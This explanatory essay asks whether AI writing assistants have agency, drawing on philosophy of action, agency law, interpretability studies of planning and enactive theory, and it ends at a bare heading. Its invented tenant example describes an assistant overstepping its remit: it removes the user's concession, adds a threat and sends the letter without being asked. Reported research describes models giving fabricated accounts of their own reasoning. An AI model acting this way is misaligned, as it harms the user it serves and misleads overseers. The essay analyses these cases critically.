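# AI writing assistants and agency: whether they have it, and what acting for a user requires

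## What is an AI writing assistant, and what does "agency" mean?

An AI writing assistant is software that proposes, drafts or revises text for a person. Most current ones run on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions. People use them to fix spelling, draft a difficult email, or cut a report by half. During 2026, several of the large makers updated their assistants so that they can now send emails as well as write them.

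Makers call these newer products "agents" or "agentic". Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists already used the word "agent" in different senses. Whether a writing assistant has agency therefore depends on what the software does and which meaning the speaker intends.

### How an assistant produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Everything goes in as one long sequence of them: the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the draft that needs work. From that sequence the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A procedure known as decoding picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the computation runs again on the slightly longer text until a token comes up that marks the end. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply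 is

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Decoding doesn't have to pick the most likely token every time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so one draft can lead to several different continuations. *CoAuthor* (2022) collected a dataset of people writing with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and varied only the randomness, not the model itself. A writer who pressed the tab key got five suggestions in a pop-up box, and could choose one or dismiss them all by continuing to type.

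An AI writing assistant revises text the same way it drafts it, by generating text. The model generates either a new version of the passage or a description of which words to replace, which ordinary software then applies. When the model generates a new version, a sentence from the original survives only if the model generates it again, so an offer or a qualification can disappear from a letter without any step that deletes it.

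The user then accepts, edits or rejects the result. In the experimental editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), the writer presses a button, and a suggestion of at most one sentence appears at the cursor in light gray. Pressing Tab accepts the text up to the next punctuation mark and turns it black. *MindCopilot* (2026) treats the exchange as a series of such decisions, each of which changes the state the assistant uses to make its next suggestion. Accepted words become part of the input, so a phrase accepted without much thought in the first paragraph can affect what the assistant suggests in the third.

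Three additions extend this loop. The first is memory. A bare language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a product's "memory" is usually a store of notes that the software adds to the model's input. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its assistant Claude has since July had a memory made up of separate entries, which Claude reads and updates during conversations and users can edit or delete. If a note says that a user likes short letters, the assistant can then write a short one without being asked.

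Planning means that the system generates a list of steps and works through them, feeding the result of each back into the input. Tools let those steps have effects outside the conversation. The model generates a command in a fixed format, such as one to search a mailbox, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the result as text. For example, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 could only read and search until July 2026, when Anthropic added tools for drafting, sending and organising email, which an administrator has to switch on. These tools did not change how the model generates text. A command to send an email is also a string of tokens, and it takes effect because the surrounding program carries it out.

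### Four types of assistant

Product names and features change quickly, so it is safer to sort assistants by what triggers them and where their text ends up.

The oldest type is the spelling and grammar checker. It compares text with what is usual or correct, marks the differences and suggests small corrections one at a time. Many checkers ran for years without a large language model. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes how larger models then led researchers to pursue other aims, such as inspiration and story writing, and to treat the software as an "active writing partner" rather than the prediction or correction tool of earlier work.

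A chat assistant drafts on request. The user describes what the text is for, gets a draft and asks for changes until it is good enough. In Claude, for example, drafts have opened beside the conversation since June 2026, according to Anthropic, and a user can highlight a passage and type the change they want made there. For a long time, the user also had to take the finished text somewhere else and send it. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Outlook* still describes that division of labour for email, in which the user can keep, discard or change a draft before pressing Send. Other products are moving away from it. *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*, from Digital Trends, reports that OpenAI let users send an email from inside the chat in June 2026. In August, 9to5Google reported that Claude can answer a Gmail thread and send the reply without the user seeing it first,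 if the user asks for a reply and has chosen not to require approval.

The third type, the document editor, makes changes across a whole text. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* describes a feature, formerly named Agent Mode, that creates, rewrites and formats content directly in the open document. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, the older Copilot suggested changes from a side pane, while the new one takes a goal, works through it and makes the changes itself. The user can undo them, and if Word's Track Changes is on, the edits are tracked. Some effects are easier to miss, such as the loss of a colleague's comment, which Microsoft warns may happen when Copilot edits the commented paragraph.

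The last type is the inbox assistant, which watches incoming mail, drafts replies and can send them. Google's version is Tasks in Gemini, until recently called Gemini Spark. According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, users can instruct it to draft replies, send emails and sort messages by priority, among other things. It can run at set times or when a condition is met. It differs from a chat assistant with a send button because the user gives a standing instruction once and a later event starts the work, perhaps while the user is asleep. Microsoft's calendar features work similarly. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, gives the example of an instruction to always decline meetings with "office hours" in the title.

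Such assistants do not always send messages unattended. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, written under the product's earlier name, lists sending communications among the actions for which Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation first. It also warns users that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. The email service Superhuman leaves sending to the user. Its Auto Drafts feature, as Vohra describes it in *Introducing*, attaches a draft to every message that needs a reply, and the user edits and sends it. Some users delegate even less. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler lets three assistants (Meta's Muse, ChatGPT Dots and Claude Duet) decide which emails deserve his attention, but in *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) reports turning down every reply they draft, partly because he wants to know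 what they are telling people in his name. He is only one columnist and an early adopter, but his habit shows that users may not let a product do everything it can.

### A letter to a landlord

In an invented example, a tenant whose heating has failed drafts a letter to the landlord. The letter asks for a repair, offers to wait until the end of the month, and contains the phrase "I would of written sooner". The tenant gives the draft to a writing assistant that has access to their email account, and asks it to correct the letter and make it firmer.

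The assistant changes "would of" to "would have". It sharpens the tone. It deletes the offer to wait until the end of the month, adds a threat to withhold rent, and sends the letter.

The tenant asked for the first change, and any decent checker could have made it. The tenant also asked for the second, though "firmer" doesn't specify how firm. It is less clear whether the request covered the deletion. Removing the offer could count as making the letter firmer, since the offer softened the deadline, but the tenant had decided to make that concession. The tenant never mentioned the action threatened in the letter and may not be free to take it. Nobody asked the assistant to send the letter. A chat assistant without a mail tool could have produced the same bad draft, but the tenant would have seen it on the screen and had time to object. A confirmation prompt like the one Google describes would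 have given the tenant the same chance, provided the tenant reread the letter before clicking.

### Four senses of "agency"

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, and to act intentionally. A gust of wind and an angry tenant can both slam a door, but only the tenant acts. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents for software engineers, points out that philosophers who write about agency are concerned with intentionality and with how an agent's mental states cause what it does. In this sense, the question about the letter is whether deleting the offer was something the assistant did or just an event in a machine. Theories of action differ on what would settle that.

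Engineers mean something less demanding, and they have never quite agreed on a definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the word through computer science from a formal vocabulary of 1993, which included properties such as being "reactive", or responding to events in the world. By 1999, one definition covered anything that takes input from its environment and produces actions that affect it, usually in a continuing interaction. A spelling checker that monitors keystrokes and underlines mistakes would arguably qualify. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a stricter list, which requires computer agents to operate autonomously, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The inbox assistant comes much closer to meeting these requirements than the spelling checker does, though its goals mostly come from the user.

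None of this requires a mind like a person's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes this explicit with the example of a robot that can cross a room and do complicated work there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Some computer scientists used a stronger notion of agency that included belief, intention and obligation. Two of them, Wooldridge and Jennings, warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term" without discussion. Judging by its title, the 2025 paper treats that warning as having come true.

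In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with power to affect the principal's position towards third parties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) contrasts legal agents, who extend the principal's legal personality, with agents in computer science, which are tools that extend what a person can do. Economists call company directors the agents of shareholders, but *Governing AI Agents* notes that, according to the standard American summary of agency law, that relationship lacks the defining features of "true agency".

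In the psychological sense, agency belongs to the user. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) defines a writer's perceived agency as the extent to which the writer feels in control while using the system. Carrera and colleagues built three co-writing systems with identical functions and different appearances. The agent-like system resembled a conversational partner, the second a set of tools and the third magic. They then interviewed 18 writers, each of whom had used one of the three. The tool-like design shifted the points at which writers expected control, and the agent-like design drew attention to the AI's contribution of ideas. A sample of 18 is too small to show how large such effects are, but the design does separate how a program presents itself from what it does, which are easy to confuse. "Agentic" in this study describes the presentation. ChatGPT,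 which Carrera and colleagues take as typical of the agent-like style, refers to itself as "I" and displays its text bit by bit, which follows the way the model generates text and also looks very much like somebody typing.

### How arguments slide between them

Google describes Tasks in Gemini as "a true AI agent" that can act on the user's behalf. Suppose the tenant had used a product described this way. The landlord might argue that the assistant is an agent and that what an agent does in the course of its job binds the principal, so the tenant has threatened to withhold rent and must answer for it.

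Each premise sounds acceptable, but the first is true in the engineering sense of "agent" and the second in the legal sense. The first means that the assistant is software that pursues goals with tools. The second means that a party to whom the principal has given authority can bind the principal within the limits of that authority. No conclusion about the tenant follows from these two claims. Logicians call this mistake equivocation, and writing the intended sense into every premise shows what is missing. Here the argument also needs the premise that the tenant, by asking for a correction and connecting an email account, gave the assistant the authority to send threats. The landlord may be able to show this, but calling the assistant an "agent" doesn't establish it.

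The tenant could make the opposite mistake and draw a legal conclusion from a philosophical claim. The tenant might argue that the assistant has no intentions and so is not an agent, which means nothing it sent can count against anyone. But even if the assistant intends nothing, a legal rule might still attribute the letter to the person whose account it came from, and whether any rule does so is a legal question.

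A user's feeling of control also cannot settle whether an AI writing assistant is an agent. Suppose the tenant had clicked "accept" on every change and felt in charge throughout. That feeling is evidence about the tenant's experience, but it does not show that the tenant was the only agent involved and the assistant a mere instrument. A redesign of the buttons might have changed the feeling while the software went on doing exactly the same things.

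Moving from one sense of "agency" to another is sometimes legitimate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* does so openly. It drops the requirement of human-like mental states but still finds agency law valuable for analysing AI agents, particularly the rules on disclosure, scope of authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents. This is an argument from analogy, and its strength doesn't depend on the two fields sharing a word. It has to show, for each rule, that software given a task resembles a person given a task in the respect that matters to that rule.

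## Does a writing assistant act on intentions and reasons?

The tenant's offer to wait until the end of the month disappeared from the letter to the landlord. The assistant may have removed it intentionally, or the offer may have been lost, as a line can be when a typist copies a page. Philosophers of action usually start from the idea that agents act for reasons and that those reasons explain what they do, but they disagree about what acting for a reason involves. Donald Davidson, Elizabeth Anscombe and Harry Frankfurt gave three influential answers.

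All three had people in mind. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one: whether a given behaviour is an action, and whether the system can act at all. Nobody seriously doubts that healthy adults can act, so theories of action concentrate on distinguishing their actions from their reflexes and twitches. With software, it is unclear whether the system can act at all. Wong argues that researchers have to deal with that doubt first, although doing so requires some idea of what an action by such a system would look like. The missing offer is a useful test case.

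### Three accounts of action

Davidson held that a person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief together cause the behaviour in the right way. A tenant who wants the heating repaired, and believes a letter will get it repaired, writes one. The desire and belief are both the tenant's reason for writing and the cause of it. Davidson's example of the wrong way is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. His desire and belief cause the other man to fall, but he does not drop him intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully spell out what "the right way" is.

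On this account, the assistant would need states that work like a desire to make the letter firmer and a belief that the offer weakens it, and these would have to cause the deletion in the right way. An assistant that rewrites the whole passage could drop the offer without meeting any of these conditions, perhaps just because the new paragraph had already reached a natural end. An assistant that outputs an instruction to remove that particular sentence is a better candidate for acting on a reason, though the tenant would see the same result on the screen.

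According to Wong's summary of Anscombe, whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957, people act intentionally if and only if they can say, from their own point of view, why they are doing what they do. They need not have rehearsed the reasons beforehand. Someone who is asked why and replies "I didn't realise I was doing that" rejects the question, and was not doing that thing intentionally. Anscombe added that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he did.

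If the tenant asks why the assistant deleted the offer, it will probably give a good answer, such as that the offer undercut the deadline. But the model generates this answer from its input, which now includes both versions of the letter, and anyone who compared them could have given the same explanation. That would put the assistant in the detective's position, and it would be in the shopper's only if its answer drew on whatever led to the deletion.

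Frankfurt objected that causal theories focus on what came before the behaviour, when they should focus on whether the agent guides it while it is happening. In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but the car's movement is under his guidance because he would steer or brake if he needed to. Some bodily processes correct themselves without being actions. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, but a mechanism in the body controls this rather than the person.

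On Frankfurt's account, whether the assistant acted when it edited the letter depends on what it would have done if the edit had gone wrong. For example, the letter might read as a refusal to negotiate without the offer. An assistant that compares its draft with the request and revises it might restore the offer, which is something like the driver's readiness to steer. A model that generates one reply and stops can adjust what it writes next to fit what it has already written, but it can't go back and change a sentence. Even a system that checks its work might resemble the pupils more than the driver, and software has no obvious line between what the whole system guides and what a mechanism inside it regulates.

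### Do language models plan ahead?

An assistant's behaviour alone will not show whether it has states that function as intentions, so some researchers have looked inside the models. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, writes rhyming verse. The researchers used a second network that approximates the model's internal activity with 30 million "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept or word. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, it ended the second line with "rabbit".

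Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had generated any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the rhyming line, with no rhyme in place until the last word, as a model that generates one token at a time could do.

The researchers changed these features to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. The features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" feature promoted comparisons using "like a", and suppressing it changed the middle of the line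 to suit "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Across all the behaviours they studied, their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

An intention commits its holder to a course of action and guides its execution. The "rabbit" feature is active before the line begins and affects the wording that leads to the rhyme. This guidance is close to the causal role Davidson had in mind, at least over a single line. There is less sign of commitment. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, as they might be in a poet who hasn't decided yet. When an artificial intervention introduced "green", the model wrote towards it even though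 it does not rhyme with "grab it". A poet who noticed this would have a reason to stop. The comparison is a little unfair, because the intervention may be too strong for the rest of the network to correct.

Results from other models are mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the rhyme study, sets a stricter standard. Under it, a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare the way for that word. One test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" correctly, the model needs some representation of "accountant" first. Among the open Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) succeeded consistently. Switching off the features for the planned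 word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and boosting them helped models that had failed. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

A model can also hold information about a coming word without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. This worked in the largest model of each of three open families. They then replaced that internal state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the completions switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, the switch had almost no effect, even though the classifiers could predict the rhyme from that state. These models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Similarly,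 evidence that a writing assistant's internal state encodes "remove the offer" would not show that this information guides the edit unless changing that state also changed the edit.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a version of the rhyme experiment on four open models much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and could not find the plan. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme at the end. Replacing the model's entire internal state at that point changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems fair because the models were so much smaller and the tools for finding features were different.

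Rhyming well is therefore poor evidence of planning, because models can produce rhymes in different ways. The same may be true of editing, which none of these four studies tested. An aim such as "make it firmer" has to guide a whole letter, whereas a rhyme is one word at the end of a short line. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that newer and larger models may plan further ahead, but that is an extrapolation. Some assistants also list their steps before they edit. The tenant could read such a plan without special tools, but would still need to know whether the assistant had followed it.

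### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with the 1 carried to the tens column. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, but learned to add in a different way.

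This mismatch is less damaging to Anscombe's account than it may seem. People who add two numbers in their heads don't know what their neurons are doing either. Anscombe's question is why someone does something, and "to find the total" would be a good answer however the adding was done. So a model could be wrong about how it added the numbers and still give a true answer about why.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes researchers giving Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. Sometimes the model worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead there, so the written steps looked like reasons for an answer that had actually come first. On another problem, which required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it in the model's internal activity.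 On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match what they found inside. Anthropic presents these as individual cases and gives no rates, so they show that stated reasoning can be faithful or invented, but not how common either is.

The tenant cannot tell whether the assistant's explanation describes what caused the change or was worked out afterwards from the finished letter. The offer might have gone missing because firm letters in the training data rarely contain one, and the assistant might then explain, plausibly, that it removed the offer to protect the deadline.

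Some evidence suggests that models can report on more than the text in their input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers injected a representation of a known concept into a model's activity and compared the model's reports with what they had injected. In some scenarios, models detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, surveys related findings, including that models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe this tendency even though their fine-tuning data never explicitly mentioned it.

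These two results make it harder to insist that a model could only infer its reasons from evidence, as a detective would, though neither shows that it knows what it is doing in the ordinary way people do. A more direct test would change whatever led to the deletion, keep both versions of the letter the same, and see whether the assistant's explanation changed.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues on more general grounds that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. Keshet starts from the claim that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed to a course of action and has to answer for it, but we don't usually blame someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, because they have made no such commitment.

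Keshet's next premise is that this kind of agency requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. "Intentionality" here means being about something, which is a wider notion than having intentions. A thermometer that displays 22°C seems to be about the temperature of the room, but only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic. People show that they regard their actions as their own when, for example, they make a promise understanding what it commits them to, and can later admit that they broke it.

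The third premise is that agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. It consists in acting for reasons and being the author of one's actions, and unpredictability does not add to it. Keshet then argues that language models meet neither requirement. Sampling picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the tenant's request might produce one letter with the offer and one without. On Keshet's view, the system did not weigh the offer or commit itself to removing it in either run. Systems that generate several candidates and select one also fail to meet the requirements, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and do not recognise reasons as reasons. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

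Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, so variety in a model's output is not a sign of freedom. But this settles less than the title suggests. Developers can remove the randomness altogether by setting a model always to take the most likely token. If a language model makes anything like a choice, it does so in the computation that produces the probabilities, which is where the "rabbit" feature had its effect. Keshet's point about sampling leaves open what that computation contains.

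The conclusion also does not rule out agency. A two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor has done something, though nobody holds the child morally responsible for it. An assistant could likewise act without being open to blame. To rule out agency, Keshet would also have to claim that all agency is commitment-bearing, which is hard to accept because small children and animals seem to act without bearing commitments.

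Keshet's account of training is incomplete too. Keshet says that models learn to predict the next token in existing text and that sampling plays no part until they are in use, but this describes only the first stage. As Ward notes, developers typically go on to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that the model's behaviour also depends on how people or scoring systems judged its outputs.

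### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the causal role it plays. If some state in the assistant does everything an intention does, then it is an intention, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. This answer works better against someone who judges by behaviour alone, because functionalists usually also care about how internal states affect one another. (Keshet separately rejects the intentional stance, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if ascribing them helps to predict it.) Experiments like the one on "rabbit" are directly relevant to whether a state in the assistant plays the role of an intention.

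So far the rhyme experiments support only part of what functionalists would need. A person's intention usually settles a question and affects other decisions. For example, a tenant who intends to wait until the end of the month will not book a plumber for tomorrow. The experiments show a representation that guides one line of verse, but they did not test whether it would last through an interruption or rule out later choices that conflicted with it.

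Ward also points out that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. If a different font or an extra blank line would have saved the tenant's offer, it is hard to accept that the assistant deleted it for the sake of firmness. Researchers could test this by adding to the request that the tenant has already promised the landlord to wait, then varying the formatting and the order of the instructions. An assistant that kept the offer because of the promise, whatever the formatting or order, would be responding to reasons in at least a thin sense.

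Keshet would reply that the assistant still had not recognised the promise as a reason. The two sides disagree about whether recognising a reason is anything more than responding to it in the right pattern, through the right internal causes. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis but takes no position on what that basis is. Without an account of what makes a brain's states meaningful to the person whose brain it is, it is hard to check the crucial premise that a network's states lack such meaning.

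Keshet's best argument is that models trained only on text learn words through their relations to other words and have no independent contact with what the words are about. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. Changing that representation changed the model's moves. This complicates Keshet's argument because it shows that prediction can produce states that track something besides the sequence of symbols. Freire and colleagues nevertheless warn that a match between internal states and the world does not establish that a model represents the world, and they find no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in current systems.

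### Can the words have meaning without an intention?

The assistant wrote a letter telling the landlord that the tenant would withhold rent. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that such a sentence could be meaningful even if the assistant had no thoughts about rent, because what gives a sentence its meaning is a separate question from what gives a thought its meaning. Grindrod finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental intentionality, but thinks their outputs are still meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists.

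Grindrod draws partly on Ruth Millikan's theory that words and other linguistic forms have functions. People keep using a form because of what it does for speakers and hearers. As Freire and colleagues explain the theory, a form has intentionality when it performs its function through a mapping between the form and some state of affairs. Grindrod argues that language models exploit such mappings when they produce words, whereas the ant and a wave that happens to leave the same marks do not.

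This weakens the comparison with the thermometer. People also depend on a shared language. The tenant did not invent the word "rent" and can use it without being able to define it. Keshet therefore can't infer that a model's sentences mean nothing from the claim that it lacks mental states. But the argument about responsibility requires only the claim that the assistant does not stand behind what it writes, and Millikan's theory does not contradict that claim. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that even if the theory is correct and applies to language models, it does not show that the models carry out the mapping intentionally.

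Grindrod also sets aside the question of what speech acts a language model can perform. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as promising, apologising or threatening. Philosophers disagree about whether models have the communicative intentions that speech acts might require. Freire and colleagues report that Montemayor argued GPT-3 lacked these intentions because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in joint activities. Attah has since argued that models may have them in a weak sense, which depends on the range of choices open to the model. Keshet's objection applies most strongly to this proposal, since a model can have thousands of possible continuations without choosing among them.

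The philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning is more demanding. As Ward describes it, to mean something by an utterance is to intend that the audience respond, and to intend that they recognise this intention. To threaten the landlord in this sense, the assistant would have to intend the landlord to see that it was trying to get a response. The tenant had no such intention, having never mentioned the rent. If the assistant had none either, nobody meant the threat, even though it was clear.

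## Must an agent have goals, a stake or experience of its own?

The tenant wrote to the landlord because the flat was cold, and a bad letter could mean another month without heating. The assistant had nothing comparable to lose, since it would go on working in the same way however the landlord responded. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference matters more than any plan researchers might find inside the model. They hold that an agent has to act to keep itself going, and that its goals come from that need.

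This view belongs to the enactive approach, which explains minds through what living bodies do in their surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave it an unusually exact form in *Defining Agency* (2009). They compared definitions from robotics, computer science and biology and found that most described an agent as a distinct system that acts by itself in some environment, according to goals or norms. They then worked out what each part of that description requires.

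### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Barandiaran and colleagues' model case is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. It swims roughly straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. When the sugar concentration has been rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it ends up where there is more sugar. The bacterium detects only whether the concentration is going up or down. It has no map and, as they point out, no access even to the fact that it is moving through space.

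The first of their three conditions is individuality, which means that the system itself, not an observer, sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism produces its parts, including the membrane that holds them together, and would stop without that membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Formally, each process in the system depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

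Normativity, the second condition, means that the system has standards of its own that it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food and die, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how it is organised, regardless of what a biologist thinks. The tremors of Parkinson's disease don't meet this condition. The person's body produces them, but they are not actions because they serve no goal of the person's.

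The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of what it does. This is harder to define than it sounds. The agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look nearly identical for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require something weaker, which they express in three equations:

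dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because each side changes the other. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. A diver, for example, uses leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air under gravity. The bacterium changes how it interacts with the sugar whenever it alters the rhythm of its flagella.

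A system must meet all three conditions to be an agent. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one acting. Together, the conditions describe a self-maintaining system that regulates its interactions with the environment in ways that help it maintain itself.

The definition does not exclude machines from the start. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A network of habits, for example, could maintain itself in the required way.

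### Two failures and a partial pass

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. It finds that language models fail the individuality condition because people build, power and maintain them, and a model's own activity neither produces the model nor changes it after training. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform that text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

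Models also fail the normativity condition. During training, a formula called a loss function measures how far the output is from the target, and developers choose both the formula and the target. Nothing in the model deteriorates if it writes the tenant a bad letter.

Interactional asymmetry is less clear-cut. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a bare language model as reactive, because it produces the next word in response to a prompt. But each word then becomes part of the input, so the model partly shapes its own later output. Memory, planning and tools increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a system that has them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes. An inbox assistant that writes itself a plan, searches the mailbox and revises the plan based on what it finds does much more to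 shape what happens than a model that answers one question. Barandiaran and Almendros think such a system partly meets the condition, but can't be an agent while it fails the other two.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models would easily qualify as agents under theories that require only drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella is drawing such an inference, and a language model can draw the same one. Barandiaran and Almendros reject these theories as too liberal because they would let a system's output count as action when it might be a mere event.

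### Purposeful and purpose-structured

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish purposeful action from "purpose-structured" operation, which explains how an assistant can write purposeful-looking letters without having purposes. In purposeful action, the agent has a purpose throughout and cares whether the action succeeds. A purpose-structured operation follows a pattern that came from other people's purposes.

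People who wrote complaint letters wanted something, so they described the problem, made a demand and set a deadline. A model trained on many such letters learns to produce the same sequence. Fine-tuning then makes its output "purpose-bound", meaning that readers can usually recognise it as a sensible response. Like a road sign, a letter the model writes to a landlord has derived intentionality, but at one more remove, because its structure comes from letters that other people wrote for their own reasons.

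This is a plausible explanation of the threat to withhold rent. Many firm letters from tenants probably contain one, and the assistant may have reproduced the pattern without aiming to frighten anybody. But people also learn to write complaints by reading them, and a person who copies a template can still act purposefully. So we can't tell from the pattern's origin whether the assistant acted purposefully. Barandiaran and Almendros need another difference between the assistant and a person using a template, and they suggest one that can be tested.

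### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Someone with a purpose tends to notice when things are going wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that language models can often find errors in their earlier output when someone asks, but claim that the models never "realize" a mistake without being prompted. They take this as a sign that the models have no standards of their own.

This is no longer true as a general claim, and it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which says that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. These models generate a long working-out before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training one such model by rewarding correct final answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution, point out a problem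 and try another approach, without a user telling it that anything was wrong.

Models can be poor at correcting their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors in models' own answers and in users' messages. Models without reasoning training failed to correct the errors in their own answers nearly two-thirds of the time, even though they could correct them when they came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models had the ability but often didn't use it unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang et al., 2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that once a model had reached an answer, further checking rarely changed it. Some of what reads like self-criticism may therefore have little effect.

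Most of the problems in these studies have a correct answer, unlike a letter to a landlord. A reasoning model might catch a wrong date in the tenant's letter but fail to flag the deletion of the offer to wait, because whether that deletion is a mistake depends on what the tenant wanted.

Barandiaran and Almendros could accept all this and reply that DeepSeek chose what to reward, so the model was correcting itself by someone else's standard. That is a reasonable defence, but they could then no longer use unnoticed mistakes as evidence. Their argument would depend on the claim that a system's standards must come from its need to maintain itself.

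### Goals from other people

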